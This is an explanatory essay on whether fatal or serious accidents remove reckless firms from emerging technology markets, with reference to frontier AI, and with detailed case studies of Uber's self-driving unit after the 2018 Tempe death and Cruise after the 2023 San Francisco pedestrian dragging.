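# Do serious accidents drive reckless firms out of emerging technology markets?

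## The claim that markets remove reckless firms, and how to test it

Market selection for safety is the process by which unsafe firms lose customers, money or permission to operate, and safer firms take their place. The argument for expecting it in new technologies is roughly that a company that rushes an unproven product to market will eventually kill someone or lose its customers' savings. Customers and backers will then abandon it, and more careful rivals will take over its business. If this is right, a government can regulate a young industry lightly, since the industry will shed its worst firms by itself. If it is wrong, or right only over decades, careless firms may set the pace for everyone else. The question matters a good deal for frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because their products could harm many people who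 never bought them.

### The case that carelessness does not pay

*Airline Safety* (Gattuso 2013) makes the claim most bluntly. Gattuso wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ten days after an Asiana jet crash-landed in San Francisco and killed three passengers. Fatal accidents involving US carriers fell from 46 in the 1970s to 30 in the 1990s, and to nine in the decade before he wrote. When Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978, critics had predicted that they would skimp on safety to survive price wars. Gattuso explained the decline by arguing that "no one makes money by putting passengers in danger". He offered Air Florida and ValuJet as carriers that learned this through catastrophic crashes in 1982 and 1996.

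Gattuso also conceded that Congress had lifted only the economic rules, leaving safety regulation in place, and that accidents had been declining at about the same rate before 1978 as after it. These concessions weaken his argument considerably, because the falling count is as consistent with federal safety rules keeping airlines careful as with passengers' choices doing so. His only remaining evidence that the market removes firms is the two failed carriers.

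In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) made a more careful academic version of this argument. They argued that lawsuits add little to the safety of widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because customers and regulators already put strong pressure on the makers. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from poisoned capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after E. coli in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Customers also reward safety. Volvo could charge a premium for its cars, and Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting them with parachutes. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky attacked the comparison of costs and benefits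 behind the paper's policy conclusion, and Polinsky and Shavell replied that the critique did not change their view. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a similar argument for using product liability law only selectively.

These sales figures are good evidence that customers react, sometimes sharply, but weaker evidence that markets remove firms. Audi still sells cars, and Tylenol had won back a 24% share by the end of 1982 with tamper-resistant packaging and free coupons.

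A more recent version of the argument concerns robotaxis, which are much closer to AI. Cruise did not at first tell California's regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and the state suspended its permit. Its competitor Waymo publishes detailed reports and raw data on its crashes, and its ridership grew quickly. Some advocates of incident reporting conclude that the market rewarded openness. But Cruise's penalty came from a state agency rather than the market, and Waymo's riders may have chosen it for reasons other than its crash data.

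Some AI executives say the same logic already applies to them. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Daniela Amodei, president of the AI developer Anthropic, said it is "really good for business to be safe" because corporate customers dislike unpredictable models. She added that safety and business aims had coincided completely until recently, but that they now conflict over timing because customers want a new model before the company has finished making it safe to use.

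### The case that cutting corners wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, reject the claim that markets remove reckless firms. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that "corner-cutting is often competitive". Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. By their account, Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX and played them down, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies were giants of fiercely competitive industries and still are. Yudkowsky and Soares think the misconduct came from pressure to sell a high-performance product sooner and more cheaply than competitors, which is also how firms win. Their AI example is xAI, Elon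 Musk's company, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while a version of its chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

Gattuso chose two airlines that did badly, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose two manufacturers that did not, so their examples don't show how often careless firms survive. Measuring that requires a large sample that includes little-known firms. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell et al., 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years. It measured safety by claims for injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least three days or threatened permanent disability. Organisations with safe workplaces had significantly lower odds of survival. Those with claims lasted up to 56% longer than those without, according to *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety,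 study finds* (Rosbach, 2020).

Firms with more than 100 employees kept the survival advantage until their claims passed roughly $9 million in a quarter, which hardly any firm will ever reach. Firms with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claim costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing companies. That last finding partly supports the claim that markets remove reckless firms, because emerging industries contain many such companies. The results also suggest that a start-up with a rich parent company may fare more like a large firm. The study is a limited test of the claim, because the data do not show why injuries and survival went together, a firm that lasts longer has more years in which someone can get hurt, and customers rarely hear about a sprained back in a warehouse. It does rule out any general law that unsafe firms die sooner.

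David Sacks, a technology investor who later became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, applied the pessimistic view to AI on the *All-In* podcast in June 2024. He described a "Darwinian effect" in the race towards human-level AI and said that "the companies that care about safety more than others are going to lose". He called this a tragic situation, so he was not recommending it. By August 2025 he sounded more optimistic, writing in a post quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) that vigorous competition among five American companies "brings out the best in everyone". However, he was writing about progress and the race with other countries, and he did not withdraw his earlier prediction.

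The prediction had not come true by the end of 2025. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Anthropic, which markets itself as cautious, had overtaken the larger OpenAI in revenue from the interfaces businesses use to build on their models, $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. But Kahn also found that customers came largely because Anthropic's models were better at tasks such as writing code. The safety those customers paid for mostly protected themselves, through models that follow instructions and don't leak company secrets, so the sales don't show whether they would pay as readily to protect other people.

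### Five links

The claim that the market removes reckless firms describes a chain of five events, and the two camps often have different parts of it in mind.

First, people outside the firm have to notice the accident. A serious accident is one that kills or badly injures people or causes large losses to customers or outsiders. Such accidents are usually hard to miss, but Polinsky and Shavell list the exceptions: harms that are rare, appear years after the product was used, or are concealed.

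Customers then have to blame the right firm. Audi's annual sales fell from 74,000 cars to under 23,000 before a US government study attributed the sudden acceleration of its cars to drivers. Johnson & Johnson, the maker of Tylenol, did not poison the capsules that customers feared. So in two of the three most dramatic examples of customers punishing a dangerous product, it is doubtful that the firm had done much wrong. Customers can also blame a whole industry. If the public concludes that the technology itself is dangerous, careful firms lose business along with the careless one. Economists call the gain or loss that one firm's accident causes to its rivals a spillover.

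Next, the firm has to face a penalty large enough to put it out of business. The Oregon figures suggest that big, established firms can absorb large losses. Last, a safer firm has to replace it, which is the step advocates most often take for granted. The customers may go to a competitor that takes the same risks but has had better luck, or there may be no competitor.

The full sequence is less likely to occur than any one of its links. For illustration, if each of the five links held 80% of the time once the previous one had held, the whole sequence would occur in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Polinsky and Shavell's sales figures support the links from notice to penalty. Gattuso's two airlines are relevant to whether the business ends, and only the comparison of Waymo with Cruise is relevant to replacement.

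### Who imposes the penalty

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, name three sources of pressure on firms to make safe products: market forces, liability law and regulation. It helps to split market forces into customers and investors, making four sources in all, because the two groups know and want different things.

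Customers can leave within days, but they need to know how risky the product is, and Askell and colleagues point out that consumers cannot directly evaluate aviation software, let alone a complex machine-learning model. Customers also have little reason to act when the victims are strangers. Polinsky and Shavell state that market forces do not penalise a firm when its oil spill ruins fishermen or its chemical plant explodes beside people's homes, because the victims never bought anything from it. Even on its own terms, the optimistic argument does not cover such third-party harm, meaning damage to people who are neither owners nor customers.

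Investors can punish a firm by selling their shares or refusing the next round of funding. For a company with no revenue yet, this may be the only commercial penalty that matters. Researchers measure shareholders' reactions with an event study, which compares how a share price moves after an event with how it would be expected to move given the wider market. A VoxEU column on financial misconduct used this method over the three days around each announcement, and separated wrongs against customers and investors from wrongs against third parties. The column concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for third-party wrongs, because shareholders do not punish firms for them.

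Courts can order a firm to pay its victims, including strangers, and insurers can raise its premiums or refuse to cover it. The process is expensive, with legal costs in product cases exceeding a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, according to Polinsky and Shavell. A firm is also judgment-proof once the harm it causes exceeds its assets and insurance. It pays nothing for further damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent it.

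Regulators can fine a firm or suspend its permit, which stops some or all of its operations until it meets certain conditions. They can act on behalf of third parties and before a court has ruled. Whether their actions count as market forces is partly a matter of definition, but the policy argument depends on it. Someone who wants light regulation because accidents remove reckless firms cannot use cases in which a regulator removed the firm as evidence. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from speed, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety. In an emerging industry, the regulations and case law may not exist yet.

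### Recklessness and exit

A reckless firm is one that takes clearly more risk than its rivals to save time or money, as shown by evidence other than the accident itself. If the accident were proof of recklessness, every company that failed after one would count as a reckless firm removed, and no case could count against the claim. Accidents are also an unreliable sign of recklessness, because careful firms have them and careless firms can go years without one. If we treated accidents as proof, Audi would have counted as reckless in 1986 and stopped counting as reckless in 1989, when the government published its study.

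Better evidence of recklessness includes warnings that managers received but disregarded, safeguards that competitors used but the firm did not, broken rules, and concealment. Even this evidence is biased, because investigators examine the files of the company that had the accident and seldom those of its rivals. "More risk than its rivals" is therefore often the hardest part to establish. Reputation is a poor substitute, particularly in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulation that suited it, while Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys" and said that some other labs clearly disregard safety. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that scores forecasts from the podcast, rated Sacks's 2024 prediction inconclusive partly because there is no agreed ranking of which labs care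 most about safety.

A firm exits when it closes, sells or abandons the line of business in which the accident happened. A temporary suspension or a bad year is not an exit. A parent company can exit one line of business and continue its others. Pagell and colleagues counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating under a new owner, but here a sale counts as an exit. The drawback of this wider definition is that a buyer may keep the same engineers and habits, so the risk can remain after the seller leaves.

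### Removing, deterring and teaching

Accidents can make an industry safer without removing any firms. Fear of the consequences may deter a firm from taking a risk, or a firm may survive an accident and learn from it, as Johnson & Johnson did when it repackaged Tylenol. Removal can be seen in firms leaving the market, and learning in changed conduct at firms that stay. Deterrence is much harder to observe because the accidents it prevents never happen.

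Removal, learning and deterrence can also work against each other. A firm that learns from its accident no longer needs to be removed, and if it is driven out, the lesson may be lost along with the staff who learned it. Deterrence requires a firm to expect that it will survive long enough to be penalized and will have something to lose. A start-up that must win quickly or run out of money may meet neither condition. Evidence that few reckless firms exit would therefore refute the claim about removal, but it would not settle whether the threat of ruin restrains the firms that remain.

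For any particular accident, the claim comes down to these questions:

1. What happened, whom did it harm, and how soon did people outside the firm learn the truth?
2. What evidence, apart from the accident, shows that the firm took more risk than its rivals?
3. Who imposed the penalty: customers, investors, courts and insurers, or regulators?
4. How long did the penalty take to arrive, and how long did the firm last after it?
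5. Did the firm exit, and would it have done so anyway for lack of money or a working product?
6. Who took over its customers, and what shows that the successor was safer?
7. If the firm stayed, did it or its rivals change how they worked?

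## Uber's self-driving unit after the 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber sold the unit that had built the car in December 2020. The sale is weak evidence that the market removed a reckless firm, because its link to the crash is much looser than the order of events suggests and Uber is now back in the robotaxi business.

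### The crash

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not assign legal blame. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road, with a human operator behind the wheel, when Herzberg walked across pushing a bicycle where there was no crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead, and the software then kept reclassifying her.

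| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
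| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

The changes mattered because each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which it needed to work out where the object was heading. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept treating her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, although the company's operators routinely met jaywalkers and trained for them.

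The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make its cars swerve or brake violently for no reason. The operator received no alert when the delay began. Once it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to lessen the impact. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

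Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had disabled it whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and left Volvo's braking on. Uber could have solved these problems before putting the cars on the road.

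The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the last safeguard. Tempe police concluded that she had been watching the television show *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

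### Whether Uber was reckless

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB attributed Uber's failures to an "inadequate safety culture". ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management.

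In autumn 2017 ATG cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The company still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Managers therefore knew that operators used their phones, and during the same period they removed the second crew member, who was the person most likely to notice phone use.

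The NTSB investigated only Uber, so its findings don't establish that Uber took more risk than its rivals, but other evidence suggests that it did. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that for more than a year Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' cars, and that the company had sometimes described those failures misleadingly. In December 2016, after a week-long dispute, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars. Uber responded by looking for somewhere else to deploy them, according to *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (Kokalitcheva, 2016). Arizona, which became its main testing ground, did not require developers to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

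Uber fits the definition of a reckless firm fairly well, on evidence that mostly predates Herzberg's death. Its earlier crash record looks better. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and another vehicle hit Uber's in 33 of them. But minor collisions are a poor guide to the risk of a fatal one.

### The penalties

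Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing a week later, and at about the same time Uber told California it would not renew its permit there, as Hot Air's *Uber drops out of the self-driving car race... for now* (2018) noted. In May, Uber closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 vehicle operators. That summer it also shut its self-driving truck division, although The Detroit Bureau listed both the death and a legal fight with Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, among the company's setbacks.

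Arizona penalized Uber quickly, but the penalty applied only in that state, and Uber itself decided to halt testing more widely. Arizona did little to make the next company's testing safer. When the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, the state still had no process for vetting companies before they tested self-driving cars.

ATG resumed autonomous testing on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two people in it, and a new camera system alerted supervisors when the driver looked away for several seconds. ATG had removed the one-second braking delay, programmed the software to account for jaywalkers and keep an object's history, and set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager. In ATG's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than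 four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. These substantial improvements came from a firm that was still in business. ATG expected to finish its new safety management system in 2024, but by then it was no longer part of Uber.

Within two weeks of the crash, Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter, so no jury considered what the company owed them. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge Vasquez, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The only criminal penalty therefore fell on an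 employee, more than five years after the crash and more than two years after Uber sold the unit.

ATG had no customers who could punish it. It had given free rides in its test cars but stopped in November 2017 to concentrate on development. Herzberg was a third party, and Uber's ordinary passengers were not riding in the test cars.

Investors at first backed Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) despite the crash. In 2019, about a year after the crash and with the federal investigation unfinished, Toyota and its supplier Denso put $667 million into the unit, and the SoftBank Vision Fund added $333 million. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). Investors might have paid more if Herzberg had lived, but ATG's record did not prevent it from raising $1 billion.

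### Why Uber sold

By late 2020 investors had changed their minds, largely because of the cost. Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that ATG was burning roughly $500 million a year and would run out of money by the end of 2021. SoftBank, the venture firm Benchmark and others had spent months privately urging Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to reconsider, because they worried about the expense and the long wait for a product. Uber's former chief technology officer, Thuan Pham, said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* (2020) that he had repeatedly asked Khosrowshahi whether the unit was making meaningful progress and could not understand why it wasn't.

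Uber's stock market listing in May 2019 made such losses harder to defend, since the company now had public shareholders and had promised to turn a profit in 2021. The pandemic then shrank its main business, with reported ride bookings falling 75%, from $12.2 billion in the second quarter of 2019 to $3.0 billion a year later. Transport Topics (2020) described the ATG sale as part of the downsizing that followed.

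Uber also gave up other businesses in 2020, which supports that explanation. It sold its Jump electric bicycles to the scooter company Lime, as Tech Wire Asia's *From AVs to contactless deliveries* (2020) reported, and it handed Elevate, its flying-taxi project, to the start-up Joby Aviation. Vice calculated that Uber in effect paid Joby $75 million to take Elevate. No fatal crash explains either decision. Several other companies left self-driving without having killed anyone.

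The crash probably contributed to the sale. It cost ATG nine months of autonomous road testing, and the slow, one-mile restart can only have delayed the progress investors wanted. Chapman and Hull mention the death among the unit's troubles, alongside a damaging lawsuit from Waymo and the industry's discovery that self-driving would take far more time and money than expected. But the timing suggests that money was decisive. ATG's value was $7.25 billion in 2019, after the crash, and about $4 billion at the sale, according to a Reuters figure in Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). The fall came after the listing and during the pandemic. ATG could plausibly have carried on after the crash if it had been well funded. Even with a spotless safety record, it would still have been losing half a billion dollars a year inside a company that had lost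 three-quarters of its ride bookings.

Aurora, a start-up led by Chris Urmson, who had run Google's self-driving team, bought ATG. It is hard to tell whether this made the work safer. ATG, the unit with the bad record, had about 1,200 employees, twice as many as Aurora's 600 or so, and Aurora's chief technology officer had come from ATG. But Aurora planned to begin with long-haul trucking, where less can go wrong than on city streets, and ATG had already changed its practices before the sale. The sale looks more like a merger of two development teams than a case of a careful firm winning customers from a careless one.

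### What leaving cost Uber

Uber gave up its self-driving unit, ATG, on lenient terms. Under the agreement in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), it handed ATG to Aurora and invested $400 million in the company. In return, Uber received about 26% of the enlarged company and an agreement to collaborate on launching self-driving vehicles on Uber's network. At the $10 billion valuation that Chapman and Hull reported, the stake was worth about $2.6 billion on paper. Uber no longer paid for the research but would still benefit if it succeeded. By August 2023, Uber had become profitable after more than $30 billion in operating losses since 2014. Mind Matters' *Uber Achieves Profitability After Giving Up Self-Driving* (2023) pointed out that analysts had once considered driverless cars essential to that goal.

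Uber was already returning to self-driving through other companies' cars. Fortune (2025) counted more than a dozen partnerships since 2023, as well as investments in several developers. By August 2026 Uber had autonomous operations in seven cities and planned eight more by the end of the year, according to *Uber Q2* (2026). It has also announced a $10 billion plan to deploy 120,000 robotaxis (TechSpot, *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities*, 2026).

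The present fleet is much smaller. Uber aims to have 700 robotaxis on its platform by the end of 2026, according to Tessier's *Uber : réservations en hausse, robotaxis en ligne de mire* (2026). It is investing $500 million in Nuro, a self-driving developer and one of its largest bets, according to Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026). In November Uber began testing cars from Nuro and the carmaker Lucid with nobody behind the wheel in four Californian cities. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) noted that the public launch has slipped from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027.

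Uber also depends on Waymo, a competitor. Waymo's cars carry Uber passengers in Austin and Atlanta, but elsewhere Waymo takes bookings through its own app. Electrek described Uber executives publicly attacking Waymo's technology while the partnership continued. Investors have noticed this weakness. Uber's shares had fallen 28% in 2026 by early August, while the S&P 500 had risen 13%, according to 中财网's *Uber Robotaxi合作突生变故 Waymo分手拖累股价表现* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Uber had ended its Phoenix partnership with Waymo in June, and its shares dropped 4% in a day in late July on news that Waymo might leave their remaining exclusive deal. The research firm Morningstar cut its estimate of the value of an Uber share from $85 to $76, citing growing competition from Waymo.

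The analysts' stated concern was Waymo's strength in 2026, not Uber's decision in 2020 to abandon self-driving, so this was not clearly a delayed penalty for leaving. The sale of ATG is to blame only if the unit would otherwise have produced a working robotaxi, which Pham's account gives reason to doubt. About 86% of the 58 analysts following Uber still recommended buying its shares. Shareholders had put a billion dollars into the unit after one of its cars killed someone. If they were punishing Uber for leaving, other boards would have a reason to keep going after a fatal accident, which would count against trusting the market to promote safety.

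## Cruise after the 2023 pedestrian dragging in San Francisco

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, had more to lose from an accident than Uber's test unit did, because it was already charging passengers for rides in driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024. The accident did far more to cause this exit than the Tempe crash did at Uber. But a regulator and a parent company imposed the decisive penalties, and the regulator acted partly because Cruise had kept quiet about the dragging.

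### The crash

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials, and Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse the crash itself. Cruise filed both firms' reports with a state regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had.

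Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

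The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed about 21 feet in front of the Cruise car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. The Cruise car took roughly half a second to start braking. It struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. It moved off again about a twentieth of a second later.

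The car tried to pull over after the collision because its software had misjudged where the pedestrian was. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, had detected only her raised leg because the car's body blocked the rest of her. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over after a less serious one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing that.

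The car pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath. Cruise had allowed this manoeuvre to continue for up to 100 feet. The car stopped after about 20 feet only because one wheel was spinning against her legs and the system treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman used Exponent's figures to argue that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. They disagree about fractions of a second. At that speed a car needs roughly 14 feet to stop under hard braking, which leaves about a quarter of a second for the software and brakes to respond. Nobody defends the dragging, and Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven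 on without checking.

### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Some of Cruise's contractors had strong evidence of the dragging that night. One photographed a trail of blood on the road, and remote operators in Arizona had connected to the car while it was still moving. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer worked out from the remote team's data that the car had driven on with the woman underneath, and posted this in the company's emergency chat channel. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials at 10:05.

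Cruise's managers were preoccupied with early news stories that had blamed their car and left out the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The communications team told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Its senior members soon learned that this was false, but the team kept saying it, according to the programmer Dan Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The video Cruise showed to journalists ended just before its car reached her.

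Cruise disclosed slightly more to officials. That morning it briefed the mayor's office, then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars. According to Cruise, an engineer played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but his home internet connection kept freezing it. None of the Cruise staff mentioned the dragging aloud. In notes from a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Luu records that an employee wrote after the DMV briefing that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

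The video played properly that afternoon for officials from San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. They noticed that the car had started moving again, had the video replayed several times, and asked whether the woman was under it. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had never seen the full video and were as startled as the officials.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two crash reports to the agency, filed on 3 and 11 October, and included it only in a third, on 3 November. Cruise had given NHTSA the complete video on 3 October, before filing the first report. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

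It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It argued that a company trying to conceal what happened would be unlikely to give NHTSA the video. But Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators and that both Cruise and GM were its clients. Smith argued that Cruise's misleading of the public, at least, became intentional at some point.

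Cruise later admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had found. In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes make such admissions to end a prosecution, and this one concerned the written report, not the briefings. Still, it is fair to call Cruise's conduct half-hearted concealment, because it let some officials see the worst fact and hoped the others would not ask about it.

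### The warnings before October

Cruise had run driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and had charged for them since June 2022. Its cars had repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews and blocked streets. The city asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the CPUC authorised Cruise and its rival Waymo to operate driverless cars across the city anyway. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

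That request seems to have been the most serious consequence Cruise had faced for its record, but it did not change the company's plans much. On 23 October, three weeks after the dragging, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs asked a political consultant why the DMV had not answered the company's request to run more cars.

Bad publicity may have made the cars more dangerous. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis could have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road after a collision without waiting a few seconds for a remote operator's advice. He also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons, and that a driver could have prevented the dragging.

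None of this proves that Cruise took more risk than its rivals. Waymo had also removed its safety drivers, and Cruise said that the October crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had fixed the fault, and Kyle Vogt, the co-founder and chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, said no. For the next three weeks Cruise ran driverless cars that it knew might drag someone, which was reckless by any ordinary standard.

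### The penalties

California acted first, suspending Cruise's driverless permits while Waymo kept its own. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped Cruise's commercial driverless service immediately. The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing that day, set no end date for either suspension, and let the company continue testing with safety drivers, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

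Cruise halted driverless operations across the country (Hull and Welch, 2023) three days after the suspension, describing the halt as a step towards earning public trust. Vogt resigned in November, during what SFist (2024) called a "bloodbath" among senior executives. By late January, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left.

| Date | Who acted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
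| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended both driverless permits |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise | Halted driverless operations nationwide |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled the driving software in 950 cars |
| November 2023 | Kyle Vogt | Resigned as chief executive |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise | Announced job cuts of 24% |
| 2024 | CPUC | Settled its case for $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | Announced a $1.5 million civil penalty |
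| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Imposed a $500,000 criminal fine |
| 10 December 2024 | GM | Stopped funding the robotaxi business |

The fines were tiny compared with Cruise's losses. Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000 and ended up paying $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). With the two federal penalties, the total was about $2.1 million, less than Cruise lost every six hours on average in 2023. The federal settlements also put Cruise under supervision. NHTSA required two years of extra reporting on its operations, software changes and traffic violations. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years if Cruise ran a safety compliance programme and cooperated with investigators.

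All three fines were for what Cruise had failed to report, not for injuring the woman, although NHTSA's separate investigation of the driving software was still open when it announced its penalty. Cruise compensated her in a settlement that press reports in May 2024 put at between $8 million and $12 million. Even the lower figure was nearly four times the combined fines.

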